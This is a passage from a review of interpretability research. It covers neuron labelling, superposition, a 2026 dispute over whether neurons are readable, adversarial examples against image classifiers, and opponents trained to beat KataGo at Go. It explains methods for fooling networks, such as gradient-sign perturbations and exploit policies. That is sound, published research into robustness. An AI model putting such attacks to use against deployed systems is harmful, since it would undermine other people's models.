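Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had argued that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced adversarial examples, they collected the images that activated a unit most strongly, then did the same for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units in a layer. Each set of images seemed to have a common theme. But people are good at finding themes, and the researchers judged these by eye from a handful of images per direction.

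*Network Dissection* gave Bau and colleagues a way to count. They rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of units. Rotating two units with activations a and b by 45 degrees, for example, gives

r1 = (a + b) ÷ √2
r2 = (a − b) ÷ √2

If one unit detects lamps and another detects grass, a rotated unit that mixes the two responds to both. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. A classifier that reads the rotated layer can therefore be just as accurate. Yet randomly rotating the whole layer cut the number of distinct concepts that had their own detector by about 80%. Training had therefore matched units to concepts more closely than accuracy alone required.

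A network's design affected how closely its single neurons matched recognisable things. Networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations, had noticeably fewer neurons that detected a recognisable thing, although the technique usually improves accuracy.

### Switching units off

A unit can match a concept without the network relying on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity score:

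selectivity = (m − n) ÷ (m + n)

where m is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and n is its mean for all the others. A unit with means of 9 and 1 scores 0.8. The researchers then ablated units by fixing their activations at a constant value and measured the loss of accuracy. Highly selective units turned out to be no more important than unselective ones, so the units that are easiest to describe may not be the ones that matter most.

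Overall accuracy, however, can hide a large effect on one class. If a classifier has 1,000 classes and removing a unit cuts its accuracy on one of them from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the effect on each class separately in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*. They tested how well VGG-16 could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the four most important units in the last convolutional layer cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing 20 cut it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all scene classes barely changed. When they kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

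The effects are easier to see in a network that makes images. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) matched units in adversarially trained image generators with objects in the output. When they switched off the tree units in a generator of church scenes, the trees disappeared and the generator filled the gaps with plausible views of the buildings behind them. Turning on door units added doors, but mostly where a door made sense, such as in a wall and not in the sky, so later layers also affected whether a door appeared.

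Removing the units for an object did not always remove the object. In a network that generated images of conference rooms, removing the units for tables and chairs only made the furniture smaller and sparser. The experiments show that certain groups of units have a specific effect on the output, but not that each unit has only one role.

### The neuron for cats and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron, or unit, in the classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. They also found a car detector in one layer with strong connections to several neurons in the next that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The researchers took this as a sign that the network was storing "car" across neurons that had other roles, which they called superposition.

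Two neurons can store three features by giving each feature its own direction:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers, adding the results and applying ReLU. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A and B each appear at half strength. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, another feature is present in only about 2% of the cases where A is. The network can therefore represent a third feature with only occasional errors. But the first neuron's activation goes up for A and down for B and C, so no single label describes it.

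In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks that developed superposition when features were rare enough. This showed that superposition can happen, but not that it explained the cat-and-car neuron.

If large networks do store features this way, a researcher has to separate them before reading them. Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool. The autoencoder takes a layer's activations, x, and turns them into a much longer list of feature activations, f, from which it rebuilds x:

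f = ReLU(W × (x − b) + c)
rebuilt x = V × f + b

Training adjusts the tables W and V and the constants b and c to minimise

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × (sum of f)

The second term penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers then label the features instead of the neurons. Goodfire, an AI startup, built tools on this approach and applied them to a Llama 3 model.

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations it rebuilds. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a single layer usually made a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Features found this way may therefore leave out much of what the model uses.

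Studying individual neurons had some success. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched seven language models for over 100 features, using probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. It found much interpretable structure, even where features were in superposition.

### The reversal of October 2026

Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who worked on *Zoom In*, has since rejected its conclusion. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the original evidence for superposition was misread and that people can now understand most neurons directly. Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis.

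The essay revisits the car detector and its dog neurons. If the network were storing "car" in that combination of neurons, some later neuron should recover it, but Cammarata found none that did. The car circuit was also the only one of its kind that the *Zoom In* team found, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars is responding to a V shape common to both.

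The V-shape explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the neuron's responses were known, and people can find something in common between almost any two objects if they look hard enough. It would be more convincing if the neuron also responded to V shapes on things that are neither cats nor cars. Even then, a shared shape wouldn't explain how later layers tell a cat from a car when the neuron is active.

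Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He attributes this to faults in the architecture, which made the late layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made the result look worse. In a later, improved design of the same size, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, so that one car neuron in a small network corresponded to several neurons for particular kinds of car in a large one. Under superposition, a smaller network would instead be expected to pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

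Cammarata's result seems to conflict with the finding of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel that newer image networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). The results are not directly comparable, because Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether people could predict activations, whereas Cammarata modified one network and reported how many of its neurons were easy to interpret. Running Zimmermann and colleagues' test on Cammarata's improved network would show whether outsiders find it as clear as Cammarata did.

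In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a second sum u, and its activation is

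a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smoother relative of ReLU that stays close to zero when its input is strongly negative. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the activation, SiLU(g) × u, is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −4, the activation is close to zero for both values of u. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running list for that token. Positive and negative activations therefore push the model in opposite directions. They also often occur in response to quite different texts, so it makes sense to describe them separately.

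Cammarata argues that most neurons that still look polysemantic began with one function and then took on related ones, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's training history connects these functions, which might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

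The 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says the neuron can be seen as doing one job or several, depending on the threshold, and regards the 90% figure as a rough guide. It can't be compared directly with the 2023 figure of 1.7% to measure progress, because the model, the tools and the definition all changed.

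The dispute mixes up three questions that need separate answers: whether people can describe a neuron, whether the network needs only a few neurons at a time, and whether anyone understands what those neurons compute.

### Can people describe a neuron?

A description is useful if it predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

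Random text makes the 95% easier to reach. The description "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from recipes and football reports, but so might the broader "American states". The researchers therefore ran a harder test, in which a model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token from its description. They removed the neuron, put the simulated activations in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulations repaired 73% of what could be repaired. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and the best possible simulation could repair 8, a typical simulation would repair about 5.8.

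Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by their connections to other neurons, rather than by whether the inputs looked alike. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones it affected, and called each group with similar connections a "mode". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their influence. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

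A neuron's effect on the model's prediction can be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. In each case it adds the name "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure would not count a neuron that added "John" in one text and something unrelated in another.

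Weak activations remain the main difficulty. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how well texts that activate one neuron could be told apart from texts that activate others. For the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as the features of a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the transcoder's. Zimmermann and colleagues had seen a similar drop with image networks.

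### Does the network need only a few neurons at a time?

If weak activations hardly affect the output, it matters less that they are hard to describe. Tigges and colleagues tested their effect by setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the actual text, rose by only 2.9%.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small networks called experts, and one shared expert handles every token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and all the neurons in the shared expert. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, counting the shared expert. When all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping only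 the top 12% raises the loss by the same amount.

The post applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

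| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Which of these trends matters depends on the purpose. The falling share of active neurons suggests that each neuron is becoming more specialised. But the number of active neurons matters to someone who wants to follow everything a model does on one token, because a person can't read 286,000 descriptions for each token.

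The post also suggests that neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering program sorted the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

A single, well-defined task needs far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "is" and "are" after openings such as "The parents". They looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of neurons that produces the behaviour. For each candidate set C, they fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and calculated

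score = (m(C) − m(none)) ÷ (m(all) − m(none))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, and "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the preference is 4 with all the neurons working, 0 with none and 3.8 with only the circuit, the score is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. Fixing those 200 and leaving the rest alone removed nearly all of the preference, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

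Circuits built from neurons were as good as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features, which earlier comparisons had favoured. Arora and colleagues credit the change to a better attribution method and to measuring the neurons' own activations. Earlier work had measured the numbers a layer adds to the running list after mixing its neurons together. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those numbers. The researchers suggest that neurons make natural units because the nonlinear step acts on each one separately, which would also fit the finding that rotating the axes destroys detectors.

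Some of the features that learned tools find closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate, and called a feature a "neuron feature" if it read from and wrote to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. For most of the transcoders, neuron features made up about half or more of the active features in late layers, but few of those in early layers. They also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while other features varied more.

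Transcoders still capture some things that neurons miss. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the best-matching neuron did so 20.1% of the time.

An average over ordinary text can also hide rare but important behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalled that researchers took up this kind of work partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A 2.9% rise in average loss could be spread evenly across texts or concentrated in a few unusual ones where weak activations matter.

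### Does anyone understand the computation?

The sharpest objections to Cammarata concern this question. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and said the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

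These objections are compatible with most of the measurements. Labelling 90% of a network's neurons would not explain how the network works, just as listing an engine's parts does not explain how the engine runs. Cammarata concedes that the essay offers no full solution and leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Goodfire, tried to measure how much neurons can explain. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction, and used a program to find groups of neurons that repeatedly appeared together. They then tested each group on new prompts, once by removing it and once by keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers.

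One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The six are spread across six layers, one in each, that together contain 86,016 neurons. Keeping these six, along with four neurons that are active on almost everything, largely preserved the prediction. Removing all six changed it substantially, but removing any one had almost no effect because the others compensated. Tests that remove one neuron at a time, like those of Morcos and colleagues, would therefore miss the group's importance.

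The program found thousands of groups of neurons for tasks such as closing brackets, copying names and adding numbers. With groups of up to 128 neurons, the researchers could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. They could explain at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. The model has 32 layers, so even a successful explanation usually covers a small part of the computation. Some of the remaining prompts may need more neurons than the limit allowed, and the search may have missed groups for others.

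Facts seem to be especially spread out across neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. A person can recognise what each neuron contributes without knowing how the model combines them into the answer.

A partial understanding of neurons is enough for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

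## What do hostile inputs and opponents reveal about a network?

Researchers describe neurons mostly from ordinary text and photographs, so their descriptions may miss what a network does with other inputs. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to make a network get it wrong. Security researchers study these inputs as a threat, but researchers can also use them to test ideas about what a network has learned. Unlike an attribution map, which scores the evidence in one fixed input, an adversarial example shows what happens when the input changes in the most damaging way.

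### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give a correctly classified image x a chosen wrong label. Their program minimised

c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, wrong label)

The loss is high when the network gives the wrong label a low probability, and c sets how much the size of the change counts. The search succeeded for every image tested. It made AlexNet label a varied set of photographs "ostrich" with changes that averaged less than two brightness levels out of 255.

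Random changes do far less harm than deliberate ones. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still identified about half of them correctly. It got none right when the changes were deliberate, even though they were only about a sixteenth as large.

The same changes could also fool other networks. Examples built for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never fooled it. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different images.

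Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that simple addition explains most of this. Suppose a unit adds up the 784 pixels of a digit, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may change each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1. If the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers the rest, every change pushes the sum the same way:

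0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6

If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is only

0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7

The deliberate change is 28 times as powerful, and the advantage grows with the size of the image. For an image of 154,587 numbers, like those Yosinski and colleagues made, it is about 393 times as powerful, so the change to each number can be tiny.

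Deep networks respond to small changes in their input almost as a weighted sum would, so Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction the gradient showed would raise the error. This took only one calculation per image. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits when ε was 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

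An attack on a classifier without hidden layers that told 3s from 7s raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. For this classifier, the pattern of changes to the images consists only of the signs of the weights, so nothing about the model is hidden, but a person looking at the pattern would not guess that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s.

The account also explains why the same example can fool different networks. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a change that lines up with one network's weights will roughly line up with another's. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake. The hypothesis also does not explain why training produces these particular weights.

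### Meaningless images with confident labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images without starting from a photograph. Their program changed images at random, ran them through a copy of AlexNet, and kept an image whenever it raised the network's confidence in any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When the program changed pixels independently, it produced static, and the median confidence after 20,000 rounds was 21.59%. When it built images from mathematical functions, which tend to produce symmetry and repetition, the median confidence after 5,000 rounds was 88.11%. That was about the same as for photographs, yet people could not have named the objects.

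The images often make some sense once someone knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many images repeat one element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that such networks learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects. The images show that a few distinctive fragments are enough for a confident answer, but the network may still use overall structure when it classifies an ordinary photograph.

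Some of what the images contain comes from the program that drew them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise could fool networks too. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave some class a probability above 50% for 93.4% of noise images. They concluded that the elaborate patterns reflected the search method and were not needed to fool a network. The generator that Nguyen later used to draw realistic feature pictures raised the same doubt about where the pictures' content came from.

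Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by retraining networks with an extra class for fooling images. For handwritten digits, the program still found new images that fooled the network with 99.99% confidence after each of 15 rounds. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn with the same kind of functions into the "fooling" class. It had learned to detect a style of drawing, which is easier than learning to recognise objects.

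### A training set that looks mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the tiny changes in adversarial examples alter real evidence that people cannot see. People had usually taken these examples for flaws in networks that otherwise use sensible evidence.

They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label y, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ:

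useful: average of y × f(x) is above zero
robust: average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) is above zero

Suppose the first average is 0.9 for ear shape and 0.5 for a faint texture. If an attacker can lower the ear shape average by 0.1 and the texture average by 0.8, ear shape still scores 0.8, but the texture falls to −0.3 and now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards the network for using both features.

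To test whether such hidden cues exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from adversarial examples. For each image, they chose a different class, changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. To a person, the images look like normal photographs with the wrong labels. They then trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

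| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, target chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, same target for every image of a class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 scores 10%. The most striking result is the 43.7% in the last row. If every dog in the training set is labelled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will label the dogs in the test set "frog" and get them wrong. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned from the tiny changes and applied what it learned to real photographs, even though the visible features pointed to the wrong answer.

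This strengthens the worry that smoothing a feature visualisation hides cues the network relies on. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a network uses such cues, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to how it works.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six responses to the paper. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had both been sceptical, but each repeated the experiment and got the same result. Goh showed that when the target labels are random, the changes to the images can also add a trace of visible evidence for the new label. This effect explained a little of the success in that version, but Goh found no sign of it when every image of a class had the same target. Eric Wallace showed that training on another network's ordinary mistakes, which also look mislabelled,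 can produce a working classifier too.

Nakkiran went further, building adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that it had never meant to rule this out. It claimed that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful but fragile cues would remain.

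Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a way to estimate how common each case is. They replicated the two CIFAR-10 results, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. When they used examples designed not to fool other networks, accuracy dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. They then attacked one network and measured how much the attacks changed the answers of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. With changes of up to 3 brightness levels per pixel, about 40% of the successful attacks hardly affected the other networks. With changes of up to 8 levels, only 0.2% had so little effect. Weak attacks thus often exploit a quirk of one network, while stronger ones nearly always alter something that similar networks also use. It therefore helps to try an adversarial example on other networks before using it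 to learn about one network's cues.

### Clearer pictures from robust networks

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist these attacks. At each step, the program looks for the most damaging small change to each training image, then adjusts the weights to help the network classify the altered image correctly. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, changes of up to 8 brightness levels cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.1% to 0.7%. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 61.6%, which was lower than the ordinary network's on normal images but much higher on altered ones.

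Training a network on adversarial examples also made it easier to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their retrained network looked more localised and readable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) later reported that the gradients of robust networks line up with features visible to people, without any smoothing. Larger adversarial changes to the images given to these networks add visible characteristics of the wrong class instead of looking like noise, and people often take the result for a member of that class.

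Feature visualisation also works better on robust networks, because they hardly respond to the faint patterns that fill pictures with noise when the search has no penalties. The search therefore has to produce something visible. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found that plain gradient search on robust networks produced pictures that were easier for people to understand than those from standard networks, even when the search on standard networks used penalties.

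However, we can learn little about an ordinary network from a clear picture of the robust network that might replace it, since the two rely on different cues. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also cautioned that claims that robust networks see as people do rested mostly on looking at pictures. The modest gain that Zimmermann and colleagues found when they tested people is firmer evidence.

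Researchers also cannot simply delete the fragile cues from the data. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image to keep only what a robust network responded to, and ordinary training on these images gave a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network scored 42.2% under changes of up to 3 levels, against 3.7% for an ordinary one. At 8 levels it scored only 2.0%, and most of the successful attacks used fragile cues that similar networks shared, so the network had learned such cues from images that were supposed to lack them.

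### An opponent for a Go program

An attacker who changes pixels can create images that no camera would produce, but an opponent in a board game can only make legal moves. The final score also decides the winner, so nobody has to weigh competing arguments as a debate judge does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

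In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. It then searches through possible continuations, and "visits" measure how much it searches before each move.

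Wang and colleagues trained their opponents against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. Each opponent could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to its weights. The opponent trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first opponent exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while the scoring rules still favoured the opponent, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second opponent, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second opponent won all 1,048 games against the defended version without search, and 95.7% of games when that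 version used 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Against the undefended version with 10 million visits per move, the second opponent won 72% of 50 games.

The opponent that won these games was otherwise weak at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Since KataGo beats professionals, the opponent must be exploiting a specific weakness to beat it.

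A strong Go player on the team studied the games and described the trap. The opponent first forms a small group of stones in one quarter of the board that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones gradually join into a ring. The opponent then slowly encloses the ring from outside. In one game this took more than 100 moves, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

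More search helped KataGo only up to a point. Researchers gave it a billion search visits in each of five positions where it had one last chance to win, and it chose a losing move every time.

A person can learn the trap, unlike a pattern of pixel changes. The team's expert used it without a computer's help and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win. The trained opponent also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but a beginner would expect to win no games.

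### How far retraining helped

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. Within months, the original opponent won only 5.9% of games against a new version without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against one that used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two further defences. One was a contest of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest opponent and the opponent then trained against the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of network. Each defence failed against some newly trained opponent:

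| Version attacked | Opponent's method | Visits per move | Opponent's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | Long ring, from a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81 |
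| New type of network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round contest, each new KataGo also beat nearly all the earlier opponents when allowed a little search.

But the next opponent usually won with a ring of a different size or with a different group inside. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all the rings equally well. If KataGo had learned a general rule for judging rings, the differences should not have mattered. Its successes seem to come from familiarity with particular shapes, much as the retrained ImageNet network had learned to detect a style of drawing.

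### Looking for the cause inside KataGo

The games show which positions KataGo misjudges but not which calculation goes wrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that the network might have learned a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested this with the new type of network in the table, a vision transformer, whose attention stages can connect distant points on the board directly. It had trained only on its own games and, with enough search, reached the level of top human players. It still lost to rings, so the mistake does not require a convolutional design. The researchers now suspect training by self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about rings. This remains untested because all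 the programs in their experiments had learned mainly through self-play.

Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The difference completed or broke a ring but left the safety of every group and the best next moves unchanged. KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgement, because almost nothing else had changed.

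The researchers then compared the activations for each pair. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo before and after its training on rings. As a check, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out.

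That narrows the search, but the channels may only pass on an error from earlier in the network. The retrained version began to differ sharply from the original at around layer 21. Wang and colleagues warned that layer 26 might not be the source of the error, but suggested intervening there. A researcher could, for example, copy those channels' activations from the position with the broken ring into the one with the complete ring, and see whether this corrects KataGo's estimate of its chances.

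## Can competing networks force a model to show real evidence?

An attribution map marks parts of an input after a network has made its decision, so the network may really have relied on something else. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, made the evidence part of the decision. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a text, and a second network, the classifier, sees only those words. They trained the two together to minimise

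(prediction − true rating)² + λ1 × (words selected) + λ2 × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The second term keeps the selection short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. A block of four words in the middle of a text produces two switches, while four separate words produce eight. The selector is trained without labels showing which words matter.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with separate star ratings for look, smell and palate. In about 1,000 of the reviews, people had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect. When the networks predicted the rating for look, the selector kept only 14% of the text, and 96% of the words it kept came from sentences about the beer's appearance. When they predicted the rating for palate, 80% of the selected words came from sentences about palate.

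### A private code

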